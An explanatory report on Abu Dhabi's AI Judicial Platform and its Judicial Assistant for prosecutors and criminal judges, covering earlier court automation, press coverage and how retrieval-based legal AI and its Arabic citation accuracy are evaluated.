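# Abu Dhabi's AI Judicial Platform: what it does, how it is checked and what is known about it

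## What Abu Dhabi announced and what has started

The AI Judicial Platform is a software system that helps judges and prosecutors decide cases in Abu Dhabi, the largest of the seven emirates of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The Abu Dhabi Judicial Department (ADJD), which runs the emirate's own courts and public prosecution, announced the project on 28 July 2026. The first phase began operating on 28 September. It gives prosecutors and the criminal courts a tool called the Judicial Assistant, which analyses certain types of case, recommends a decision and drafts the judgment. A human prosecutor or judge makes the final decision. ADJD plans to extend the platform to the rest of the courts' work in stages over 18 months.

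In July, ADJD referred only to AI, without saying what kind. Software that writes judgments and cites authorities very probably contains a large language model, an AI system trained on a great deal of text that produces new text in response to a request. Such models are prone to hallucination, meaning they produce false or unsupported output that reads as fact. The familiar example in legal work is a citation of a ruling that no court gave.

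ADJD describes its platform as decision support, meaning software that advises a person who remains responsible for the decision. An automated decision, by contrast, takes effect without a person approving it, as when a speed camera's computer reads a number plate and sends out the fine. Whether ADJD's label fits depends on what the person does with the advice. If a judge signed every draft unread, the software would in effect be making the decisions, even though they would legally be the judge's.

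### The courts, and who stands behind the platform

The UAE's constitution lets each emirate keep its own courts or leave its cases to the federal ones. Abu Dhabi, Dubai and Ras Al Khaimah have long kept their own. Abu Dhabi's courts have three levels: courts of first instance, courts of appeal, and a Court of Cassation that reviews points of law. Federal courts still hear some cases that arise in the emirate, including crimes against state security. An ADJD system therefore does not extend to Dubai's courts or the federal courts unless they adopt it.

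The UAE's law is much more uniform than its court system. Federal statutes define most crimes and set criminal procedure for the whole country, and Abu Dhabi's judges apply them. The UAE has a civil-law system, in which statutes are the main authority. Earlier rulings guide judges but don't strictly bind them, though rulings from the highest courts carry considerable weight.

The public prosecution is also part of ADJD. In the UAE, prosecutors count as members of the judicial authority, as judges do, so a tool for "members of the judicial authority" is for both judges and prosecutors. Prosecutors direct investigations and decide whether a case goes to court. For some minor offences, they can impose a fine by written order without a trial.

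ADJD is large and already fairly digital. It processed over 778,000 electronic requests in the first half of 2025, according to Ishnaneh (2026) in *Litigation 2026*, a guide for practising lawyers. ADJD's head of planning says its courts took an average of 39 days to decide a case at first instance in 2025, and 26 days on appeal (Gulf News, *Abu Dhabi Judicial Department launched 108 initiatives to eliminate government bureaucracy*).

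Two financial free zones, the Dubai International Financial Centre and Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), are outside this structure. Each has its own civil and commercial law, based on English common law, and its own courts, which work in English. Criminal cases from both zones go to the ordinary prosecutors and judges. ADGM's courts are not part of ADJD, so "Abu Dhabi's courts" in news about the platform does not include them.

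ADJD's partner in the project is the Department of Government Enablement, which is in charge of digital services and AI across Abu Dhabi's government. Its best-known product is TAMM, the app and website through which residents deal with the emirate's offices. In a statement on 30 September 2025, the Department of Government Enablement (2025) said the government was reaching "operational scale" in its use of AI in all departments. The court platform fits that programme, but it also means that a department of the executive is helping to build software that advises judges. ADJD did not explain in July how the two departments divide the work or which of them controls the system once it runs.

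### The announcement of 28 July

Nearly all the solid information in the July coverage comes from one text by WAM, the Emirates News Agency. WAM is the UAE's state news agency, and the country's newspapers often print its reports with few changes. Aletihad, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, carried the English version under WAM's name, and most of the same wording appears in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi to launch world’s first AI judicial platform in September 2026* (2026). Because both papers printed the same release, their agreement doesn't confirm what it says.

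The text describes only early progress. ADJD and the Department of Government Enablement had held coordination meetings "to discuss the implementation" of the platform. A joint steering committee, chaired by ADJD's undersecretary, Counsellor Yousef Saeed Al Abri, had discussed a "proposed work plan" for extending the platform across the full judicial workflow. The committee expected the first phase to begin in September, with the rest to follow in stages over 18 months.

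On the same day, Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan described the "launch" of the platform as a new global achievement for the UAE in a post on X, in English and Arabic, which Aletihad printed. Sheikh Mansour is the UAE's vice president, a deputy prime minister and the chairman of ADJD, so the word "launch" was not an outsider's misunderstanding. Yet ADJD reported that day that it was discussing a plan.

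The two statements are compatible because official announcements use the Arabic word in the post, *itlaq*, both for unveiling an initiative and for switching on a service. Emarat Al Youm's *منصور بن زايد* (2026), published the next morning, has "launch" in its headline and, just above it, a line giving September as the start of work. Readers outside the Gulf had less information. HSF Kramer, an international law firm, told its clients that the UAE had launched the platform on 28 July, which could easily be read to mean that judges were already using it. The first phase was not available to judges until two months later.

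Two months is a short time to go from a proposed plan to a working tool for criminal courts, so part of the software probably already existed. Four weeks before the announcement, an ADJD committee on AI, also chaired by Al Abri, discussed a project called "legal assistant for judgments" and changes to the prosecution's computer system, according to Al Bayan's *قضاء أبوظبي" تناقش مشاريع مبتكرة لتوظيف الذكاء الاصطناعي في الخدمات القضائية* (2026). The legal assistant project may have become "Judicial Assistant", which has a similar name and seems to have much the same purpose, but this is only a reasonable guess.

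The July text contains almost nothing about what the platform would do. Al Abri promised an "integrated suite of smart solutions" for various stages of litigation. He expected faster completion of cases and greater accuracy and quality, but gave no figures for any of these benefits. The text doesn't list functions, mention criminal cases or describe a single task that a judge might hand to the software. ADJD's averages for 2025 could serve as a baseline for speed, but they cover cases of every kind, and the first phase concerns only some criminal ones.

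The July announcement said the platform would work "under full human supervision and validation". Where the English version has "validation", the Arabic has a word closer to "verification". In both versions, the promise covers two activities. Supervision can mean watching over a system in general, while verification means checking a particular output, which is more demanding. The announcement did not specify who would do the checking or at what point in a case.

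### What the press added

Much fuller descriptions appeared within days. The legal publisher LexisNexis (2026) summarised a Gulf News report of 28 July that listed individual functions, none of which appears in the WAM text. Two months later ADJD described its first tool, making it possible to compare the three accounts.

| Function | WAM text, July | Gulf News, as LexisNexis summarised it | ADJD's description, September |
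| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Analysing cases | No mention | Automated analysis of case files and documents | Analysis of specific types of case |
| Finding legislation | No mention | Instant access to laws and regulations | Drafts cite legal texts |
| Finding earlier rulings | No mention | Rapid retrieval and comparison | Drafts cite earlier rulings |
| Recommending | AI to "support" decision-making | Recommendations and analytical reports | Recommends decisions |
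| Drafting | No mention | Memoranda and judicial documents | Drafts judgments |

The press list therefore proved fairly accurate. The LexisNexis summary does not show whether the reporters had a briefing or made an informed guess. It cites unnamed officials as saying that the system does not replace judges, which agrees with what ADJD published later. It also cites unnamed experts who forecast lower costs and stronger investor confidence, but this forecast deserves little weight because no figures or reasoning support it.

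ADJD's September description of what the platform drafts goes further than the press reports from July, before the department switched it on. The press referred to "memoranda and judicial documents", which could mean case paperwork such as summaries, notices and internal notes, whereas ADJD referred to judgments.

HSF Kramer's note to clients gives almost the same list, including the "analytical reports". The lists are so similar that the firm probably relied on the same reporting, so the note adds little independent confirmation. It also credits the platform to the UAE as a whole, a mistake many outlets made. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Unveils AI-Powered Judicial Platform, Rollout Begins in Sept* makes the same mistake in its headline, and places the platform beside a federal plan for AI agents to support half of federal government operations within two years. That plan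 belongs to a different level of government. Unlike most coverage, the article notes that nobody has independently verified the claim that the platform is the first in the world.

Reports from farther away were less reliable. According to the social media teaser for *Феміда на алгоритмах*, by the Ukrainian technology writer Тітаренко, AI in Abu Dhabi will begin to issue court rulings, under human supervision, from next year. The teaser is wrong about both the AI's role and the date. WAM's text described AI that supports decisions, and the September start was two months away. The article itself is more sober and presents the judge as a kind of editor who signs the machine's draft, which is unflattering but still describes decision support. Тітаренко also expected the gains to come in labour disputes and small civil claims, but ADJD began with criminal cases.

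Life.ru's Russian report *Первый в мире судебный ИИ заработает в Абу-Даби в сентябре* (2026) cites WAM as its source that the system will run under the strict control of human operators, but the WAM text doesn't mention operators. An operator runs a machine and need not be a judge, and a defendant would have much less protection if technicians oversaw the AI than if the judge did. The July text never identified the supervisors, and the Life.ru writer filled the gap. Another Russian report, Erin's *В ОАЭ запустят первый в мире судебный ИИ* (2026), attributes the plan to Abu Dhabi's ministry of justice. The emirate has no such ministry, and the project does not belong to the UAE's federal Ministry of Justice.

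### The start of 28 September

On 28 September 2026, ADJD and the Department of Government Enablement put the first phase into what Emarat Al Youm's *«قضاء أبوظبي» تبدأ التشغيل الفعلي للمرحلة الأولى من منصة الذكاء الاصطناعي القضائية* (2026) describes as actual operation. The word "actual" distinguishes this start from the launch Sheikh Mansour had announced in July. The steering committee had forecast a September start.

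Al Abri called it the start of a new stage in the department's digital transformation, one that would combine intelligent technology with the experience of human judges and shorten procedures. He also included the first phase in the 18-month timetable. The July wording could also be read to mean that the 18 months would begin only after the first phase ended. If ADJD is counting from the September start, the whole platform should be in place by about the end of March 2028. In July the department did not list the later phases or give dates for them.

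The best account of the Judicial Assistant is the one-sentence summary at the top of Aletihad's *قضاء أبوظبي" تبدأ التشغيل الفعلي للمرحلة الأولى من منصة الذكاء الاصطناعي القضائية* (2026). The sentence is long, and nearly every phrase in it either establishes a fact or leaves one unclear.

The users are members of the judicial authority in the public prosecution and the criminal courts, so the supervisors left unidentified in the July text are the prosecutors and judges themselves. Defence lawyers are not listed as users. The office that brings the charge and the court that rules on it thus have the same assistant. The summary does not explain whether a judge can see what the software recommended to the prosecutor in the same case, or whether the software starts afresh when the file reaches the court. This matters a good deal because, if the same analysis travelled with the file, the judge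 could take an early mistake for independent confirmation.

The tool supports the analysis of "specific types" of case. UAE law sorts crimes by seriousness into felonies, misdemeanours and contraventions, and the phrase could cover bounced cheques and traffic offences or drug trafficking, where a conviction can mean many years in prison. Starting with a narrow, repetitive class of minor cases would be cautious, because the files look alike, past decisions are plentiful, and the penalty at stake is a fine. Abu Dhabi may have done so, but the phrase "specific types" is only weak evidence of it.

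The platform recommends decisions, but the summary does not specify which kinds. For a prosecutor, these could include whether to charge, drop the case or ask for more investigation. For a judge, they could include a verdict, a sentence or a ruling on a smaller matter such as bail. Some of these are much harder for software than others. Proposing a fine for an offence that the defendant admits is close to looking up a tariff, whereas proposing a verdict in a contested case means weighing witnesses' accounts against each other.

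The platform also drafts judgments that cite legal texts and earlier rulings. The citations make the drafts much easier for a judge to check. They are also where a hallucination would do the most harm, because a reference to an article of law or a numbered ruling looks like the most dependable part of the page. Drafting carries different risks from recommending, because a judge who rejects a draft has to write a new one, while rejecting a recommendation takes only a second.

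ADJD's summary ends with a safeguard. It says the member of the judicial authority makes the final decision, relying on professional judgement and the law, and that the AI's recommendations neither bind that person nor affect the independence of the decision. ADJD can make the recommendations non-binding by rule, but no rule can guarantee that they won't affect a judge's independence. That depends on how people behave once they have seen an AI's answer, and the summary offers no evidence that their independence is unaffected.

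The summary names only one tool. The July plan was for a suite, so the first phase may include others, and the later phases presumably will. The platform will not cover civil, commercial and family cases, which bring far more people to court than criminal cases do, until those later phases.

### What the announcements leave out

Neither the July announcement nor Aletihad's summary of the September start names the developer. ADJD may have used Inception, a foreign supplier or its own staff. Inception, which belongs to the Abu Dhabi AI group G42, is an obvious candidate because the Department of Government Enablement (2026) announced a partnership with it in February to build AI into the government's core operations. However, that agreement covers procurement and human resources first, and the department's statement does not connect Inception with the courts.

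The announcements also do not identify the model. An ADJD system could run on a commercial language model from abroad, an open model hosted by the department, or a model trained for Arabic legal text. With a foreign commercial service, case files might leave the country and the supplier might change the model's behaviour with an update. If ADJD ran the model on its own machines, it would control where the files went and when the model changed, but it would also have to find the model's faults itself.

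The two texts do not describe the training data. The drafts cite earlier rulings, so the software must have access to a collection of them, but this does not show that it was trained on them. A system trained on Abu Dhabi's past judgments to recommend sentences would tend to reproduce the good and bad habits of the judges who wrote them. If it only looks judgments up, those habits have less influence on its recommendations. Outsiders cannot tell from the announcements which of the two the Judicial Assistant does.

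Al Abri promised accuracy, but neither text contains an error rate. The tool would need several: how often a citation is false or irrelevant, how often the analysis misses a fact in the file, and how often the recommendation differs from what a careful judge would have decided alone. The last is difficult to measure even in principle, because judges disagree with one another. Anyone with the drafts and a law library could easily count the false citations.

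Neither text includes a price for the first phase or the full 18 months. Efficiency claims are hard to assess without one, particularly in courts that already report an average of 39 days at first instance.

The most serious gap in the two texts is evaluation. Neither mentions a trial, results, or an outside body that examined the system. Before a tool like this goes into criminal courts, one would expect its owners to compare its output on closed cases with the courts' decisions, and then to try it with a few judges before the rest. ADJD may have done this before 28 September. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *United Arab Emirates* (2026), an academic survey of AI in the country's justice system, covers only the period up to March 2026, four months before the announcement.

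## What the courts had already automated

ADJD had used software in criminal cases for years before the platform started. Some of it only counted cases or filled in forms. Other programs issued orders without a judge's approval, and by June 2026 ADJD could cancel an arrest warrant automatically as soon as the wanted person paid a fine.

### The criminal courts' program of 2022

ADJD announced a program for following criminal cases in August 2022, according to The Filipino Times' *AI systems to help speed up criminal case follow ups* (2022). The department described it as machine learning, a kind of AI that finds patterns in past data instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

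The program counted completed, pending and adjourned cases and tracked defendants held in custody while their cases continued, according to Mansour Al Marzouqi, president of the Abu Dhabi Criminal Court, in an ADJD press release on Zawya, a business news site. Court managers could use the figures to speed up cases, which could matter a good deal to defendants in custody. A person still had to notice the delay and act on it.

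The program also copied information into draft judgments: the names of the accused, the articles of law they were charged under and a description of the charges. It could record whether the court gave judgment in the defendant's presence or absence. The judge still had to supply the verdict and the reasons. None of these functions obviously needs machine learning, since an ordinary database can count cases and fill in a template.

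ADJD was also working on electronic judgments for cases that end by conciliation, where the two sides settle, or by waiver, where the victim gives up the complaint. Al Marzouqi's examples were assault, verbal abuse and destruction. The plan also covered offences too old to prosecute. These cases suit automation fairly well, because the outcome follows once the court has established one or two facts. But those facts can be hard to establish, because a computer can't tell from a filed waiver whether someone threatened the victim into filing it.

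Al Marzouqi did not say whether a judge would approve each electronic judgment, and there is little sign that ADJD ever introduced such judgments. In March 2026 the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice still described the update as a work in progress, citing press coverage of the 2022 announcement. Al Abri did not mention electronic judgments when he listed the department's automated services in June 2026.

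### Orders that follow a payment

ADJD first automated real decisions in enforcement, the stage at which a court makes people pay what they owe. An enforcement judge can ban a debtor from travelling, order an arrest or freeze a bank account. In late 2023 ADJD began testing a system that cancels these measures when the debtor pays, and adopted it in January 2024.

Saeed Al Riyami, president of the Al Ain Court of First Instance, described the old procedure to Gulf News and other media. The debtor paid and then applied to have the measure cancelled. A judge confirmed the payment, sent the file to accountants for updating, issued a decision and wrote to the relevant authorities. This took nine steps and about nine days. Under the new system, the debtor pays through the app or website, and the software generates the judge's electronic signature and cancels the measure at once.

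The order therefore carries the signature of a judge who has not read it. According to Aletihad's *ADJD adopts system of automatic cancellation of payment-related enforcement decisions* (2024), judges and enforcement officers receive an alert about the cancellation, so they can follow up a mistake but not prevent it. The debtor can download the order and show it at a police station, or travel if the measure was a travel ban. Banks receive the orders that release money.

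In about two months of testing, the system processed 1,537 cancellations, including those of 481 vehicle seizures, 415 arrest warrants, 278 travel bans and 277 seizures of funds and accounts. Arrest warrants and travel bans, which restrict a person's liberty or freedom to travel, made up about 45% of the total. The system cancels a measure only if it depends on payment and the debtor has paid in full, with any interest. Wrongly recording a debt as paid harms the creditor, since the debtor might leave the country, while missing a payment means the debtor may still face arrest. ADJD announced how fast the system worked, but not how often it made either mistake.

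Al Abri gave the fullest list of automated services after a meeting of ADJD's Committee for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial and Notary Services. As Emirates 24|7's *Abu Dhabi Judicial Department reviews AI initiatives to advance judicial, notary services* (2026) reported on 8 June, he said that ADJD handled the following without human intervention:

- requests to the public prosecution and the criminal courts
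- orders lifting search notices, travel bans and arrest warrants as soon as a person pays a fine

He added that "smart systems" also dealt automatically with:

- requests to the courts and in enforcement cases
- the removal of restrictions from enforcement files after payment
- all requests to open enforcement files in tenancy cases
- payments of money to enforcement applicants, the people to whom a debt is owed

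The first item probably refers to paperwork, although a request to a criminal court could also be something as serious as an application for bail. Al Hammadi, in *Abu Dhabi Prosecution launches smart services package*, described 35 prosecution services that run without human intervention. The ones he named include certificates confirming that no appeal has been filed, statements of how long someone has been in detention, copies of judgments and the payment of fines. For most of these, the software only has to look up a record and issue a document. An error could still do harm, for instance if a certificate made a judgment look final while an appeal was pending.

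Unlike lifting a travel ban, which helps the person who paid, opening an enforcement file in a tenancy case starts a process against the other party, often a tenant who owes rent. Al Abri did not say whether an official reviews the file before the next step. If a judge must still order any eviction or seizure, the automation saves little more than clerical work.

A service for traffic fines comes closer to judging a case. Drivers in Abu Dhabi can ask the prosecution to transfer a fine to the court, either to contest it or to have it reduced. Gulf News reported in October 2024 that ADJD now accepted these requests immediately and that the court applied the reduction without human intervention. The driver then paid through a link sent by text message. A reduced fine is a court outcome, but it favours the driver, so few would challenge it. The article doesn't explain how the system sets the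 reduction or what happens to a driver who denies the offence.

These are automated decisions in the strict sense, and the UAE's data-protection law, where it applies, lets people object to them. Al Abri said the committee was concentrating on clear "operational controls" to keep the systems within UAE law, but he did not describe the controls. The committee also reviewed plans to train judges and staff. Al Bayan reported that at its meeting three weeks later, the committee discussed the "legal assistant for judgments", using AI to sort complaints, new technology for auctions, cyber security and a smart assistant for notaries.

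### Notaries without a notary

ADJD also runs the emirate's notary services, which certify documents such as contracts and powers of attorney. In 2025 it promoted "instant" versions of some of these services. The user logs in with UAE Pass, the national digital identity, and chooses a standard template in Arabic and English. The system fills in the parties' details and fetches supporting documents from other government offices. Gulf News reported that nobody reviews the clauses, because they are standard. Users who need a notary speak to one by video call.

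ADJD later extended this to a wide range of powers of attorney, including some for inheritance, shares and vehicles. Fast Company Middle East's *Abu Dhabi launches fully automated Power of Attorney service* reported that users need neither an appointment nor a video call and can cancel the document online. A power of attorney lets one person act for another, sometimes over valuable property. A notary normally checks the signer's identity and whether the signer understands the document and agrees freely. UAE Pass can check only identity, so an elderly person whose relative holds the phone has less protection than before.

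In the first half of 2025, ADJD counted more than 47,000 public notary transactions, over 10,000 private ones, 27,525 authentications and 3,047 marriage contracts. It did not separate the instant transactions from those that a notary handled, so the figures show little about how much of the work is automated.

Later totals are even harder to interpret. Emarat Al Youm's *قضاء أبوظبي" تنجز 447 ألف طلب إلكتروني خلال النصف الأول من 2026* (2026) reports that ADJD completed 447,603 electronic requests in the first half of 2026. This is over 40% below its total for the same months of 2025, yet the newspaper presented it as a success. Emarat Al Youm's *«قضاء أبوظبي» تحقق 405% نمواً في المصادقات الرقمية خلال الربع الأول* (2026) reports that digital authentications rose by 405% to 637,000 in the first quarter of 2026. Demand is unlikely to have moved so sharply in opposite directions. ADJD may have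 changed what it counts, or some automated services may no longer need a request.

### Predicting behaviour in prison

ADJD also runs the emirate's prisons, which a law transferred from Abu Dhabi Police, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office. In January 2026 an ADJD committee approved several AI projects for the prisons. Al Hammadi, in *Abu Dhabi Judicial Department adopts AI-driven projects for correctional centres*, listed smart security, behavioural detection, rapid response and a system that sends inmates' requests directly to the courts. Al Abri also mentioned "behavioural prediction systems" and completing tasks "with minimal human intervention".

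Guards can check a camera system's report of a fight by going to look, but a prediction of a fight is harder to check. It singles out a person who has not yet done anything, and if guards separate the inmates first, nobody can easily prove it wrong. Al Abri did not specify which behaviour the software would predict or what would happen to an inmate it flagged. A transfer to isolation would be much more serious than a visit from a doctor.

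Lexis (2026) headlined its news summary "Deploys AI Systems", but the text describes only an approval. The prison projects should therefore count as plans unless ADJD reports that they are running.

### How the platform differs

The table below sorts the main services by what they can do to a person and by whether anyone approves the result first.

| Service | Legal consequence | Human approval before it takes effect |
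| --- | --- | --- |
| Tracking criminal cases | None directly | Staff decide what to do with the figures |
| Copying names and charges into drafts | None until the court gives judgment | Yes, by the judge |
| Electronic judgments (planned in 2022) | End of the criminal case | Not specified |
| Prosecution certificates | Proof of something on record | No |
| Standard powers of attorney | Another person may act for the signer | No official; the signer approves |
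| Lifting restrictions after payment | Freedom to travel, no arrest, or access to money and vehicles | No; in the 2024 system judges receive an alert |
| Reducing traffic fines | A smaller penalty | No |
| Opening tenancy enforcement files | Start of enforcement against the other party | Apparently not |
| Predicting inmates' behaviour (approved in 2026) | Not specified | "Minimal" intervention |
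| Judicial Assistant | Possible conviction and sentence | Yes, by the judge or prosecutor |

ADJD's fully automated systems mostly act on facts that another computer can confirm, such as a payment. The Judicial Assistant helps with questions that can't be settled this way, including what a court should decide and why. Aletihad reports that ADJD leaves these questions to a judge or prosecutor, which is a sensible way to divide the work.

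It also makes the earlier gains in speed a poor guide to what the platform can achieve. Cancelling a travel ban went from nine days to a few hours largely because judges and accountants stopped checking each payment. ADJD can't save time on judgments that way without breaking its promise of human verification. Any time saved has to come from research and writing, and judges will save less of it if they check the drafts properly.

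However, ADJD had tried AI on sentencing before. Its first project, in 2017, predicted how long criminal cases would take, according to Al Bawaba's *Abu Dhabi to Harness Artificial Intelligence in Judicial System* (2017). In June 2019 Khawla Al Qubaisi, the department's IT director, told Khaleej Times that courts had been using another system since 2018 to help judges sentence offenders. It learned from past cases to predict whether a defendant would commit a new crime or fail to return to court, using risk factors such as age and previous convictions. She expected dangerous offenders to receive long prison terms and others to receive lighter sentences.

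It is unclear what became of this system. ADJD's 2022 press release doesn't mention it, and the Oxford survey doesn't list it among the courts' tools. If judges used it as Al Qubaisi described, AI was already influencing prison terms in Abu Dhabi about eight years before the platform. Unlike the earlier system, the platform also drafts the judgment.

Abu Dhabi's wider plans favour more automation. The emirate aims to have the world's first fully "AI-native" government by 2027, with AI in all its services, and has set aside AED 13 billion (about $3.5 billion) for the strategy. In September 2025 the Department of Government Enablement counted over 100 uses of AI in more than 40 government bodies, and described software that handles routine approvals. The department did not say how much of the money would go to the courts. The strategy also calls for all government bodies to use a "sovereign"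 cloud, which stays under the state's control. If ADJD's platform follows that policy, case files are less likely to leave the country.

### The federal prosecution's tools

The UAE's federal prosecution, which is separate from Abu Dhabi's, has its own AI projects. In October 2024 it announced a system after signing an agreement with AI71, a company that belongs to the Advanced Technology Research Council. Mayyeri's *UAE Federal Public Prosecution Unveils AI-Powered Digital System to Revolutionize Criminal Justice* says the system could search the law, organise the facts of a case, annotate multimedia evidence and link a case to precedents.

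A year later AI71 demonstrated a Virtual Assistant for Prosecutors at GITEX, a technology fair in Dubai. According to the company's release on Zawya (2025), it summarises cases, suggests questions for an investigation and points out inconsistencies in the answers. It can also generate referral orders, which send a defendant to trial. The company did not explain whether the assistant fills in a form or composes the argument for a trial.

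At the same fair, the federal prosecution and Presight, an AI and data analytics company, launched a translation system called Bayan. According to Presight (2025), it uses a language model trained for legal text to transcribe and translate interrogations, producing a bilingual record within minutes. An error could attribute to a suspect something they did not say. Licensed translators still have to verify every translation made for judicial purposes. This safeguard is more definite than a general promise of supervision because it specifies the check and who must do it.

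In August 2026 the federal prosecution still described its AI as "assistive" when it showed its work to a delegation from the Interior Ministry, Al Bayan reported. The AI71 and Presight announcements show that UAE companies were already developing software to organise criminal case files and search the law nearly two years before the Judicial Assistant began operating. The announcements do not mention ADJD, so they are not evidence that either company built the Abu Dhabi platform.

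## How such a system reads a case file and finds the law

Aletihad reported that the Judicial Assistant's drafts cite legal texts and earlier rulings. To write a draft, the software has to extract the facts from a file of reports, statements and forms and find the law that applies to them. ADJD has not published the platform's design, so this section describes how comparable systems work.

Such systems typically use retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a document collection and passes the most relevant extracts to a large language model, which uses them to write an answer and cites them. Without the search, the model relies only on what it learned in training, which covers some countries' laws far better than others'.

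In July 2026, Alrajeh asked three free models that had no search which article of a law governs a given matter (*Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, 2026). The models named a wrong article in 0–6% of their answers about the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and in 60–77% of their answers about Saudi Arabia's data-protection law. Asking in Arabic or English made little difference, so the errors came from weak knowledge of Saudi law, not weak Arabic. In 91% of the wrong citations, the model reported a confidence of at least 0.8 out of 1.

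The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron-3-Super-120B, which are weaker than the best current ones, and usage limits cut the sample from 720 planned answers to 372. Newer models may have narrowed the gap. But UAE criminal law gets far less attention online than the GDPR, so a court would be unwise to let a model cite UAE law without looking it up.

### From paper to facts

A criminal file can contain typed reports, handwritten statements, photographs and recordings. Optical character recognition turns images of pages into text, and speech recognition transcribes recordings. Small errors matter in Arabic script because several letters differ only in the number or position of their dots, and the zero in the numerals common in Arabic documents is a dot. If the software misses a zero, it reads 100 grams of a drug as 10. The search may then return the article for the wrong quantity,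 and nothing in the draft will look odd. ADJD already receives many documents electronically, so its software may often skip character recognition.

Next, a language model picks out the parties, charges, dates and events and puts them into fixed fields. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) describes a pipeline of this kind for US appeal briefs. The software converted each document to text, split it into sentences and grouped the sentences by topic. A model then extracted the case name, quotation and legal claim for each citation. The model could only copy exact strings from the original, so it could not add words of its own.

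That restriction is useful and easy to apply, but a model can still copy the wrong text. In a case with two defendants, it could attach a witness's statement about one man to the other. It could also list an allegation as a fact, even though a criminal court has to decide whether the allegation is true.

References to the law inside the file are also hard to extract. Abu Shairah, AlHarbi and colleagues (2025), in *ALARB*, processed over 13,000 judgments from Saudi commercial courts and found that the courts used different names for the same statute and wrote article numbers in different ways. The team ran the extraction twice, with different prompts, and kept everything either run found. This misses fewer citations but keeps the mistakes of both runs.

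### Searching by meaning

The software also has to prepare the law for searching. *Parameter Efficient Fine Tuning Llama 3.1 for Answering Arabic Legal Questions (2026)*, a study of Jordanian law, outlines the usual method, which is to split the texts into passages, convert each passage into a vector (a list of numbers) and store the vectors in a database. The model that produces the vectors gives similar ones to texts with similar meanings.

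If the software splits a statute every 50 words, it may put a penalty in one passage and its exception in the next. Shibli, Alhothali and Alharigy (2026), in *Statutory Article Retrieval from Arabic Judicial Narratives*, avoided this by keeping each article whole and putting the name of the law and the chapter in front of it. Their articles averaged only about 41 words, so they were easy to keep whole. Court rulings are much longer and usually need dividing.

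To search, the software converts the facts of the case into a vector $\mathbf{q}$ and compares it with the vector $\mathbf{p}$ of every passage. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{p})=\frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{p}}{\lVert\mathbf{q}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{p}\rVert}$$

For the top of the fraction, the software multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the results. It then divides by the vectors' lengths, so that only their direction counts. A score of 1 means they point the same way, and 0 means they have nothing in common.

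In this invented example, someone stole a phone from a parked car at night, and each vector has three numbers, which stand for theft, vehicles and night. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and no single number has a plain meaning. The facts have the vector (2, 2, 1), and the collection holds three passages, none of them a real UAE provision.

| Passage | Vector | Similarity to the facts |
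| --- | --- | --- |
| Theft from a vehicle (repealed) | (2, 2, 0) | 0.94 |
| Theft at night (in force) | (2, 1, 2) | 0.89 |
| Parking a vehicle (in force) | (0, 3, 0) | 0.67 |

For theft at night, the sum is (2×2 + 2×1 + 1×2) / (3×3) = 8/9, or about 0.89.

The repealed article ranks first because the formula doesn't measure whether a law is still in force. The software needs a separate record of when each article started and stopped applying. It can't simply delete repealed articles, since a court normally judges an act by the law in force when it happened. If the theft took place before the repeal, the old article may be the right one, so the date of the offence is one of the most important things to extract correctly from the file.

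Models that answer without searching legal texts also make mistakes about repealed articles and about which text contains a rule. When Alrajeh asked about an article that Saudi Arabia had repealed, two of four answers described what it supposedly covered. In six of nine answers about deadlines that exist only in the implementing regulations, the models attached the deadline to an article of the law itself. These samples are tiny, but the UAE also has statutes and implementing regulations, and it amends them often. Alrajeh argues that retrieval will not fix these errors unless the collection records each text's rank and amendment status.

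After scoring the passages, the software sends only the top few to the language model. If the right article is just below the cut-off, the model writes the answer without it.

### How well the search works in Arabic

Arabic is harder to search by keyword than English because it joins short words and endings to the main word. "And by the law" is written as one word in Arabic, so a search for "law" can miss it. Vector search should avoid this problem, but its results on Arabic law have been very uneven.

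Researchers have only recently had ways to measure this. *ArabLegalEval* (2024), an early set of tests of language models on Arabic law, covered legal knowledge and reasoning. It combined questions from original Arabic sources with tasks translated from an English benchmark.

Abu Shairah and colleagues tried to find the relevant articles from the facts of their Saudi commercial cases, but they called the results "extremely poor" and abandoned the attempt. They used an OpenAI embedding model, which turns text into vectors. Shibli and colleagues later tested sixteen embedding models, and OpenAI's large one, apparently the same model, was among the weakest. The earlier attempt may therefore have failed more because of the model than because of Arabic law.

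The October 2026 test by Shibli and colleagues is the most informative on this step. They used the facts of 200 invented Saudi divorce cases, averaging 265 words each, to search 381 articles from the Family Law and the Law of Evidence. An article counted as correct if that case's invented judgment cited it. A search scored 1 if the first correct article was at the top of the list, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on, and 0 if the top ten contained none. The table gives the average scores when the software searched each law separately.

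| Search method | Family Law | Law of Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vectors from Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the best model overall | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| The same vectors combined with a keyword search | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| Splitting the case into legal issues first | 0.86 | 0.70 |

On family law, the plain vector search usually put a correct article at or near the top. On evidence law it almost always failed, and when the software searched both laws together, the evidence score fell to 0.001. A likely reason is that an account of a divorce resembles the articles on divorce but not a rule about when an admission counts as proof. The same could easily happen in a criminal case, where a report of a theft resembles the article on theft but the outcome may depend on the rules for a valid confession.

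For the method in the last row, a language model (Gemini 3.6 Flash) read the facts and listed up to five disputed issues. For each issue, it wrote a sentence in the style of a statute, some legal keywords and a guess at the relevant chapter. The software searched with all three and merged the results. The best version matched runs of four characters instead of whole words or vectors. This suits Arabic because the root of a word still matches when a prefix or suffix is attached.

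This was a great improvement, but the top ten results still missed about a quarter of the evidence articles that the judgments cited. In one case that depended on WhatsApp messages, the article on digital evidence came 28th. The plain vector search didn't rank it in the top 50.

It is unclear how well these numbers apply to Abu Dhabi, because the cases were synthetic and all concerned divorce. The language model may also have drawn partly on Saudi laws in its training data when it wrote its statute-like sentences, which would help less with laws it knew less well. A stronger model may not improve this step much, since the models used were recent and larger ones picked out similar issues in a small pilot.

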